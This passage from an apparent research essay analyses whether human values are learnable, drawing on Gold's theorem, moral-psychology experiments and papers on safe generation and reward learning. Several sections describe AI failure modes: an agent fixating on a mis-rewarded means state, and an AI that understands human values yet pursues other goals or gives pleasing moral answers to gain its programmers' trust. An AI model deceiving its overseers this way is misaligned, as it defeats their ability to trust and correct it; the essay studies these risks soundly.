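We can describe such choices more exactly by treating each string as a comparison, such as "answer A over answer B", and the target as a person's complete ranking of answers. A ranking without ties contains exactly one of "A over B" and "B over A" for every pair. As with labelled strings, no such ranking can properly contain another, so any countable class of them is identifiable from the choices alone. Comparisons also show degrees of acceptability, which a set of acceptable acts leaves out.

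This argument requires that every comparison eventually appears and that the person never makes a mistake. If the person chooses at random between tied answers, both directions can appear for the same pair, and one set of comparisons can again contain another. A complete ranking also doesn't show which answers are good enough to give.

So the condition that the learner sees only positive examples approximately holds for grammar but not for human values. However, the positive result of Karbasi and colleagues requires an informant who labels every act, and no one provides such labels.

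### How people learn rules from a few examples

John Mikhail, a legal scholar who applies Chomsky's approach to ethics, argues that the moral input children receive is too poor to explain what they know. In a 2007 paper on "universal moral grammar", he points out that children of three or four already use intention to tell apart two acts with the same result. They also distinguish moral wrongs such as theft from breaches of convention such as wearing pyjamas to school. He concludes that at least some of the principles behind these judgements are innate.

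In *Rational learners and moral rules*, a 2015 talk at Oxford, the philosopher Shaun Nichols accepted that the evidence is "scant and equivocal" but proposed that children can learn more from it by using the size principle. Under this principle, if examples come at random from the right set, a smaller set that fits them all is more probable than a larger one.

Some moral rules forbid people to cause an outcome but not to let it happen. Nichols calls such rules act-based. Every violation of an act-based rule also violates the wider rule against both causing and allowing the outcome, which is Bold Bonnie's problem. Suppose half of all violations of the wide rule are cases of allowing, and a child learns of five violations, all cases of causing. The chance of this is 1 in 32 under the wide rule, while under the narrow rule it is certain, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1. *Rational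 Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, offers this kind of learning as an alternative to an innate moral grammar. Like Horning's learner, the child succeeds by assuming something about how often each example would appear.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants inferred an act-based rule after seeing just one violation. The size principle does not fully explain this, because on the assumption above one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Participants must therefore have expected an act-based rule in the first place, which could be an innate bias. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people expect act-based rules because most of the rules they have learned are of this kind. In support, they found that people who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely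 to expect the next rule to forbid allowing an outcome too. This shows that experience can change the expectation, but the original bias could still be innate.

Another group of experiments closely resembles the example of the rooms. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where the rule book for mice has only two rules. Half read that mice may visit the red and yellow barns, and half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated the green barn from 1 to 6.

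| Rating of the green barn | After two permissions | After two prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible | 1.93 | 5.74 |
| Forbidden | 5.02 | 1.52 |
| Obligatory | 1.34 | 2.36 |

The results matched those of a 2018 study by Nichols and Gerald Gaus. After hearing permissions, adults assumed that everything else was forbidden, and after hearing prohibitions, they assumed that everything else was allowed. The first assumption resembles Connie's caution and the second Bonnie's boldness. Neither works for every code, but adults switch between them depending on the kind of rule they hear.

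This habit works well if teachers cooperate. Suppose the manager of the building lists the open rooms when only finitely many are open, and the closed rooms when only finitely many are closed. A newcomer who knows this convention can identify every rule of either kind, because the form of the statements shows which kind it is. These rules could not be learned just from watching people enter, because they include all the finite sets of open rooms and the set of all rooms. Nichols and Gaus assumed something similar, that the teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative examples. In Gold's setting, the teacher doesn't have to choose helpful examples. Nichols and Gaus's participants also knew that the book contained only two rules, whereas a learner with a text never knows that the list is complete.

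Forty other adults read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. They tended to deny that the green barn was forbidden (2.68), but their rating of it as permissible (4.02) was not reliably above the middle of the scale. Stegall and colleagues then tested 103 of a planned 120 children aged four to six, using simpler wording such as "okay" and "have to". After prohibitions, older children were more likely than younger ones to say that the green barn was okay. After obligations, children drew the opposite conclusion from adults about the green barn.

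People also need to know whom a rule applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir argue that ordinary statistical inference can explain, without an inborn tribal bias, how people learn rules that apply only to their own group. According to Stegall and colleagues, this work found that by the age of seven, children infer the scope of a rule from statistical evidence as adults do.

These experiments show that people can narrow down simple rules from very few examples when they can assume something about the source of the examples. This weakens the step in Mikhail's argument from poor input to innate principles, at least for the principles tested. The experiments do not show how much children reason this way in daily life, and the ability to do so could itself be innate.

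### How much a near miss costs

Gold's learner must find exactly the right set. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a reason to demand similar precision for values in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that a future shaped by almost all of our values, with one important part missing, could lose nearly everything worthwhile. For example, a mind that shared our values but never got bored might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

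A learner that is wrong about only finitely many strings meets one of the looser standards discussed earlier. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the number of errors is a poor measure of the harm they do, because the harm also depends on how an agent uses the learner's guess. Suppose the guessed set contains a million acts, one of them terrible. An agent that picks at random will choose the terrible act about once in a million times. An agent that picks the highest-scoring act may choose it every time, if the mistake that let it into the set also gave it a high score.

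Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an exact example of a small error with the worst possible result. An agent moves between three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, a second state that is a means to the goal gives a reward of -1 per step, and the goal state gives a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time before it can move on.

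Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the goal is worth 100. A complete round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the agent's reward function is right about the common state and the goal, but assigns 5 to the means instead of −1. Under this function a round earns about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5. The agent therefore stays at the means forever, and its true reward averages −1 per step, the worst average any behaviour can produce.

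This result depends on the agent in the example being able to stay at the means easily but reach the goal only rarely. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many other, more complex settings, but their theorem covers only this one. It shows that near misses can be disastrous for an agent that maximises reward, but not how often they are.

### Acting inside the acceptable set

An agent that only has to act acceptably may not need to know all of human values. Its task corresponds to generation in the limit, which is possible for every countable class of infinite languages, even when identification is not. The agent can favour acts that all the remaining candidate codes allow.

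However, *On the Limits of Language Generation* notes that the definition lets a generator leave out part of the target. Yudkowsky's example of boredom shows why this could matter. A future filled with tiny variations on one pleasant experience might contain only acceptable acts, and each variation would count as new. The loss shows up only if the strings describe whole futures instead of single acts. For a single assistant with limited tasks, acting within a narrow part of the acceptable set may be good enough.

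Generation may also be too weak a requirement when some otherwise suitable outputs are harmful. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) describes a learner that sees examples from two unknown languages, a target K and a harmful language H, which may overlap. The examples are labelled by language, and the learner has to find or generate the strings that belong to K but not to H.

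They prove that no learner can always identify this safe set. In their construction, K contains all whole numbers, including the negative ones. H contains 0, the positive even numbers, and either the negative numbers down to some limit or all of them. The teacher waits until the learner guesses the safe set correctly for the current limit, then reveals that the next negative number is harmful too. If the learner always catches up, H contains every negative number and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

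The learner never sees a number it can be sure is safe, because any number shown as an example of K may later turn out to be harmful. It therefore has to find H from examples of H alone, which is Gold's original problem. Anastasopoulos and colleagues instead attribute the result to the learner not seeing every possible negative example, but in this construction every unsafe number is in H, so the teacher eventually labels all of them.

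Safe generation runs into the same difficulty. Anastasopoulos and colleagues require the generator to give a special signal when only finitely many safe strings exist, or none. Suppose K contains all positive whole numbers, and the harmful language H contains either every number or just the even numbers and the odd numbers up to some limit. Whenever the generator outputs an odd number above the limit, the teacher raises the limit past it. If the generator stops producing such numbers, it fails because infinitely many safe ones remain. If it never stops, the limit rises forever, so every number is harmful and the generator should have given the signal. Anastasopoulos and colleagues use a staged argument of this kind to prove that safe generation can be impossible even if the generator can check whether one language contains another.

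They also argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. A safe generator could reveal which candidates lie inside which, and a learner could then guess the smallest one that fits. But this learner is as cautious as Connie, so it never guesses L∞ on Gold's chain. The staged argument therefore supports their negative conclusion better.

Safe generation is possible if every candidate for K contains infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The generator should then choose a small candidate for K and a large one for H. Identification by enumeration is enough for H, because after finitely many steps its guess contains all of H. The guess may be too large. That mistake kept Bonnie from identifying the target, but here it only makes the generator avoid some safe strings, which is harmless as long as enough others remain.

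Anastasopoulos and colleagues add that generation is safe if only finitely many strings of K are harmful, because all of these eventually appear as examples and the generator may output only strings that have not appeared. They also warn that a very broad idea of harm can make the task impossible, because the possible harmful languages may then cover all of K. Similarly, if the candidate moral codes together forbid almost everything, the cautious agent can do almost nothing.

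### Counting the mistakes

A learner that succeeds in the limit may make any finite number of mistakes first. Mistakes like a child's "goed" are harmless, but an agent's mistakes can do irreversible damage. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, therefore count a generator's mistakes instead of asking only when the last one occurs.

A generator can make few mistakes and still make its last one very late. Suppose two candidate languages share exactly a million strings, and the teacher shows those strings first. A generator that also outputs shared strings makes no mistakes until they run out, and then makes at most one, so its only mistake may come after a million steps.

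For a class of N languages, they give a method that makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With a million candidates, that is at most 19. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the method repeats these steps:

1. It adds up, for each unseen string, the weights of the candidates that contain it, and outputs a string with the highest total.
2. After the teacher shows the next example, it sets the weight of every candidate that lacks this example to zero.
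3. It doubles the weight of every candidate that contains the example but not its own output.

Each time the output is wrong, the target's weight doubles, since the target contains the example and not the output. The combined weight of all candidates never grows, because the candidates containing the output had at least as much total weight as those containing the example. The target's weight therefore can't exceed N, so it can double at most log₂ N times. The generator doesn't need to be told about its mistakes. For finite classes, the method also achieves the best possible guarantee about when the last mistake occurs.

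For an infinite list of languages, Kleinberg and colleagues limit the number of mistakes to about 3 log₂ i if the target is the i-th language. For the thousandth language, that is at most 30. But a generator cannot always meet this limit and also have the best known guarantee about the time of its last mistake. They construct a class in which any generator with that guarantee must make at least 999 mistakes on the thousandth language.

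A version of the method also works when some examples are wrong, as some will be in any record of human conduct. With N candidates and M wrong examples, it makes at most 2(M + log₂ N) mistakes. For a million candidates and ten wrong examples, the limit is 59 mistakes.

These bounds treat all mistakes alike, so they offer little comfort if one mistake could be fatal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that, for every N, some class of N languages forces every generator to make log₂ N mistakes, rounded down. The languages in that class share too few strings for the generator to avoid mistakes by using only shared ones. An agent would do better if all plausible moral codes had many acceptable acts in common, because it could choose only those. It could also ask before acting or do nothing, but the generator in this model must output a string at every step.

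### Training data and later situations

The teacher in Gold's model chooses the order in which the learner sees examples, but not the situations in which the learner later has to act. The order and the situations can each cause failure, and solving one problem does not solve the other.

Suppose the newcomer hears about every closed room in the building on an ordinary weekday, so she knows exactly where visitors may go. If a fire breaks out the next day and the only exit is through a closed room, what she learned may not cover this case, even though the examples were accurate and helpful.

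A learner that had identified the whole target would be right in every situation, since the strings include the circumstances of each act. But a learner that has only matched the data so far could still be wrong in new situations, even if the data came in the most helpful order. Showing that people or AI systems do not learn from a malicious teacher therefore removes one reason for pessimism, which comes from Gold's proof, but they might still act badly in unfamiliar situations or when someone chooses a situation to make them fail. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version of generation with prompts comes closest to covering both, because the teacher picks both the examples and the prompts that the generator must complete.

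### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Learning the goals behind people's conduct, and not only which acts are acceptable, poses a problem unrelated to Gold's theorem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). What a person does depends on what they want and on how they turn their wants into actions. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose well, prefer coffee and always choose the opposite of what they want, or have no preference and follow a habit. If each account covers everything the person would ever do, all three predict the same behaviour.

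In Gold's model, two different languages always differ on some string, so their complete texts differ too. L₃ and L∞ are hard to distinguish only because the learner never reaches the end of the text. But for the person with the tea, even a record of their behaviour in every possible situation fits all three accounts, so no order or number of examples can help. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

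This obstacle doesn't affect a learner that only has to copy the behaviour, because it would choose tea under all three accounts. It matters for a system meant to serve people's goals better than they do themselves, because such a system has to decide which of their actions are mistakes, which requires assumptions about how people choose.

Wrong assumptions of this kind can cause errors that no amount of data will correct. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. Alice's later choices, such as whether she accepts healthy ice cream, could show which explanation is right, but only if the assistant interprets them correctly.

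A common method for learning rewards from choices assumes that people compare two short pieces of behaviour only by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider how good a position each piece leads to. They prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, the method treats the long-term value of each state as its immediate reward, even with unlimited data. In their three-state example, the method assigns a high reward to a state that is only a means to the goal, and the agent stays there forever. With an average wait of 100 steps, this happens whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01.

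## Whether a target's complexity decides how hard it is to learn

An assistant that misreads Alice's choice of vegetables is wrong about one of her values. She has many others, and some writers on AI risk argue that human values are so detailed that an AI is unlikely to end up with them. We call this the small-target argument.

### The small-target argument

The argument relies on information content, or Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object's detail by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very little information content, because a short loop prints it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives a similar example. Most strings of a million digits have no pattern, so the shortest program for one of them has to contain nearly the whole string. The exact length depends on the programming language.

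The small-target argument has three steps:

1. Human values have high information content.
2. Therefore only a tiny share of possible goals match them.
3. Therefore an AI that people produce by training will probably end up with some other goal.

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that human values have high information content. He relies on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including life, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and argues that these do not reduce to one another. Freedom often makes people happy, for example, but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would find a more efficient way to produce it, such as creating many brains set to maximum happiness.

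A short formula for values might still exist that nobody has found. Yudkowsky supposes that an exact specification takes 1,000 bytes and points out that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of that length have a description as short as 990 bytes. The real share is far smaller, because 10 bytes are 80 bits. But this count applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution and culture, so Frankena's list is better evidence. Yudkowsky also mentions a short program that could, in principle, pick out human values by rerunning the evolution of billions of species until one resembled us. Strictly speaking, such a program would mean that values have low information content, so Yudkowsky limits the claim to methods that people could really use.

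The second step is to count the possible specifications. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes, so a random one has about 1 chance in 10²⁴⁰⁸ of being the right specification. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* concludes that "a random AGI [artificial general intelligence] is highly unlikely to maximize human / humane values". If values are also fragile, so that near misses lose most of what matters, counting near misses as hits does not help much.

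But nobody builds an AI by drawing its goals at random, so the last step needs a further reason. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a recent statement of the argument. It calls caring about people in the right way "a small, narrow target" and lists ways to miss it. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might also hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people. Yudkowsky and Soares think people who rush to build superintelligence are unlikely to hit the target, though they do not claim that hitting it is impossible.

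According to the paraphrase in Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, they expect a miss because training tells us little about what a mind will want outside its training conditions. For example, it would have been very hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream. This argument is about training and would be just as worrying if human values were simple. *Against Muddling Through*, a series of posts, treats "Good is a smaller target than smart" and the difficulty of achieving goodness as separate claims. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Kaj Sotala gives up a strong claim about how hard values are to learn, which he had based largely on their complexity, and defends only the weaker claim that values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts.

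### Grammars that nobody has written down

Human grammar shows that learners don't always miss complex targets. ScienceBlog's *Why are first graders smarter than Chomsky* quotes the linguist Ray Jackendoff on the "Paradox of Language Acquisition": linguists working together for decades have not adequately described what a speaker knows, yet every normal child acquires this knowledge by the age of ten or so. A random set of rules would almost never be the grammar of English, but English-speaking children still learn something very close to it.

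Some short descriptions are very hard to find, so the linguists' difficulty does not prove that the shortest description of English is long. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short secret key into an endless stream of digits that look random. Because the program and key are both short, even a billion of these digits have low information content. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) reports a proof by Jiang and colleagues that a learner with limited computing time can extract almost no structure from the output of a secure generator. A truly random string of a million digits has very high information content, but a learner who sees the whole string only has to copy it.

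How long a description must be also depends on what the learner already has. Two moral codes might each take a thousand pages to write down and differ only on whether people may eat meat. A learner who has both codes and must find out which one Alice holds only needs to learn whether she thinks people may eat meat. A child may need to learn only a small part of a long grammar from examples, if the rest follows from the way children generalise.

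### Two inferences from Gold's theorem

Gold's theorem is about how the candidates in a class are nested, and Johnson notes that his proof would still work if every string carried an infinite amount of information. The small-target argument therefore can't rely on the theorem to show that nobody can learn a complex target from examples.

The opposite inference, that values must be learnable because children learn grammar, needs the extra premise that whatever makes children succeed with grammar also holds for an AI learning values. Children succeed because their guesses suit human languages, probably in part because earlier children shaped those languages. A construction that children regularly fail to pick up drops out or changes. Paul Ibbotson and Michael Tomasello, in an article reposted on Ellopos, describe how relative clauses often develop from separate sentences. Speakers who say "My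 brother … He lives over in Arkansas … He likes to play piano" gradually come to say "My brother, who lives over in Arkansas, likes to play the piano."

Quanta Magazine's *Impossible Languages Point a Way* (2025) reports that certain grammatical rules appear in no known language. Children filtering out rules they could not learn could explain this, but so could an innate grammar. Gold's theorem doesn't independently support either explanation. The linguist Edwin Williams wrote in 1987 that human languages must have "some very special properties" if people learn them only from positive examples. Johnson argues that even this doesn't follow from the theorem, because children do not have to meet Gold's standard.

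Moral codes may have gone through a similar filter. A code that children could not pick up from their elders would not last many generations. The Association for Psychological Science adds that children can also change or reject the values they are taught, and that each generation has to invent some new ones for a new environment. So human children can probably learn human values, at least roughly. It doesn't follow that an AI can, because no earlier AIs shaped our values.

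Whether an AI's tendencies suit human values is an empirical question. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, another page on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that upbringing works on a complex set of drives that children already have. Some children learn to be cruel and others kind, but the human brain is predisposed towards both. An AI has a different architecture and origin, so they expect it would not respond to a kindergarten as a child does.

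Language models are evidence that a different architecture is not always an obstacle to learning. The Conversation's *AI is changing scientists' understanding of language learning* describes a preliminary study in which GPT-2, an early language model, trained on only 100 million words, the number an average child might hear in ten years. The model could still predict people's next words and match some of their brain activity. Someone reasoning only from its architecture might also have expected it to fail at grammar.

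This is indirect evidence about values, because a system could be suited to learning one kind of target and not the other. The linguist Tal Linzen warns in Quanta Magazine that language models may do what humans do "for very different reasons", and such differences might show up only in unusual situations. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes seriously the worry that training produces strange, inhuman drives, but finds it less serious than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems with intermediate capabilities.

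### Counting bits of evidence

Information content does set a minimum on the evidence a learner needs. An answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit. Ten answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so with more than 1,024 candidates, at least two must produce the same ten answers. In general, a learner that must pick out any one of N candidates needs at least log₂ N bits. A child who starts with no preference among the 2³⁰ grammars defined by thirty yes-or-no parameters therefore needs at least 30 bits.

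A learner with preferences may need more or less than this. Suppose a child's inborn tendencies give the right grammar a probability of one in a thousand before she hears anything. She then needs about 10 bits of evidence to make it as probable as all its rivals together. If the starting probability is one in a trillion, she needs about 40 bits. An AI would likewise need less evidence to learn human values if its tendencies suited them, and more if they didn't.

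Thirty bits is very little compared with the roughly 4.28 million sentences a child hears by Morgan's estimate. Even 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, is not much. Suppose there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible codes, and a learner sees acts drawn at random, each with a correct label. A code that mislabels more than 1% of acts agrees with m labels with probability at most 0.99ᵐ. After 555,000 examples, the chance that any such code still fits is at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ × 0.99⁵⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. So any code that fits all the examples is almost certainly right about at least 99% of acts.

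This calculation assumes correct labels and a learner with enough computing power to find a code that fits. The remaining 1% may also contain the acts that matter most. But the number of examples needed grows only roughly in proportion to the number of bits in the specification, so high information content does not by itself make a target unlearnable.

It matters more whether the examples bear on the learner's remaining choices. Yudkowsky worries that labelled data may leave some of the 1,000 bytes ambiguous. If 50 bytes remain open, 2⁴⁰⁰ specifications still fit, and further examples help only if these specifications disagree about them. Zhao likewise argues that the limits of machine learning come from the feedback a task provides, and that larger models cannot make up for missing feedback. He ranks tasks by feedback, from those where no observation can separate the hypotheses to those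 like compiling a program, where a check settles every case at once.

Zhao places formal language learning one step below the top, at a level where evidence eventually refutes every wrong hypothesis but never confirms the right one. This holds for a learner with an informant but not for a learner with a text, because no string in a text can refute a guess that contains the whole target language and extra strings.

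Gold's theorem doesn't limit how many bits the learner receives. Choosing between {a, b} and {a, c} takes one bit, but the teacher can delay that bit for any finite time by repeating a. In an infinite class of languages that share no strings, the log₂ of the number of languages is infinite, yet the first example identifies the target. The class containing L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, together with L∞, is unlearnable even though the text never ends, so a shortage of bits can't explain why learners fail on it.

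### Limits on efficient learning

Learning can be limited by computing time as well as by evidence. In Leslie Valiant's model of "probably approximately correct" learning, the examples are random and the learner only has to be right about most cases with high probability, but it must finish in a time that grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) suggests that human values may be unlearnable in this sense because they are contradictory. It also suggests that learning them may be NP-complete or harder, which would put the task among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

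He quotes Valiant, who writes that only certain simple classes "are known to be learnable" and that most researchers expect the rest not to be. One such class is conjunctions, rules that require several conditions to hold at once. But children and language models learn English grammar well enough to use it, and no one has shown that it belongs to such a class. Valiant's conjecture concerns learners that must cope with every target in a class, and a learner that can't do that may still do well on the targets it meets.

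Yampolskiy claims only that values may be unlearnable, and the passage does not define a class of possible values that someone could prove hard to learn. Contradictions between preferences do not make them slow to learn. If a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, a learner can record all three preferences. The contradiction becomes a problem when an agent has to choose a drink for that person.

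Yampolskiy is more convincing when he warns that an algorithm can exist in theory and be useless in practice. In the calculation with 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ codes, 555,000 examples were enough, but no computer could check the codes one by one. A practical learner needs to use some structure in the candidates to avoid checking them all.

### Values that follow from other values

Yudkowsky thinks knowledge has a simple core and values do not. Two rules, to prefer simple hypotheses and to prefer those that match the evidence, help a great deal in every factual subject. A system that learns to answer one kind of factual question may therefore do well on others. Without a comparable core for values, a system that behaves well in some moral situations may fail in others.

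De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, replies that most values follow from others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten health and other things that people value. People also agree in advance that unprecedented catastrophes would be bad, and statistics about past choices would be little help here because there are no past cases.

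De Font-Reaulx turns this idea into a formula. An outcome's value to a person is its value in itself plus the value it adds by changing, in her view, the chances of other outcomes. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0, and believes that vaccination lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. An observer can also infer her dislike of flu from her decision to get the vaccine.

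De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. He does show that a learner can derive endless particular values from a few basic ones. If there were 30 basic values, each with one of 16 possible strengths, 120 bits would specify them all, and the person's other values would follow from these and the person's beliefs. But Yudkowsky's claim is about the things people value for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx's formula has to take the value of those things as given, and he does not show that there are few of them.

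The backward inference also faces the problem Mindermann and Armstrong described, since Miriam may get the vaccine only because her employer requires it. De Font-Reaulx proposes weighing such explanations by their prior probabilities, but the learner has to assume those probabilities.

Gold's problem can arise even when the target is very simple. Suppose a person accepts any act whose risk of illness is below a personal limit, which may be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, or 1. The sets of acts allowed by the limits below 1 form an infinite ascending chain, and a limit of 1 allows their union. A learner that sees only accepted acts therefore cannot identify every possible limit, although a single number describes the person completely. If the learner also sees the person refuse an act with a risk of 9/10, only nine limits remain possible.

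### Knowing a target and pursuing it

De Font-Reaulx assumes that the AI's goal is to maximise the values it has learned. Gold's model makes no such assumption, because his learner only has to name the target. An AI could describe human values perfectly and pursue something else, as a con artist can know exactly what a victim cares about.

On one view, this gap greatly weakens the comparison with grammar. A child who knows a grammar has good reason to use it, because speaking well helps her get almost anything she wants. Knowing what other people value gives no similar reason to promote it. Yudkowsky suspects that an AI that gives surprisingly good moral answers may just be saying whatever makes its programmers trust it. The small-target argument is about what an AI wants, so its defenders can accept that an AI will learn what humans value, just as children learn grammar, and still expect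 it to have the wrong goal.

On another view, the gap matters less, because a system with an accurate model of human values already has the long description, and its goal only has to refer to that part of the model. Picking one concept out of a million takes only 20 bits. Yudkowsky's definition of complexity excludes indirect solutions of this kind. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle have a goal that points at "the stuff that those creatures are trying to do", without listing every human desire. They still consider this very hard to achieve with current methods, but the remaining difficulty does not come from the number of human values.

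A target that can be picked out with twenty bits is easy to learn only if training provides those bits. "What people value", "what people say they value" and "what the trainers approve of" lead to the same action in most ordinary situations. A million examples on which all three agree provide no evidence about which one the system has adopted.

Imitation partly narrows the gap. A language model that has learned which sentences people write will write such sentences, without needing a separate reason to use its grammar. Similarly, a model that learns to imitate considerate people will act considerately in situations like those in its training. The two views differ on what it will do in other situations, and grammar is little help there, because a system's motives have little effect on whether its sentences are grammatical.
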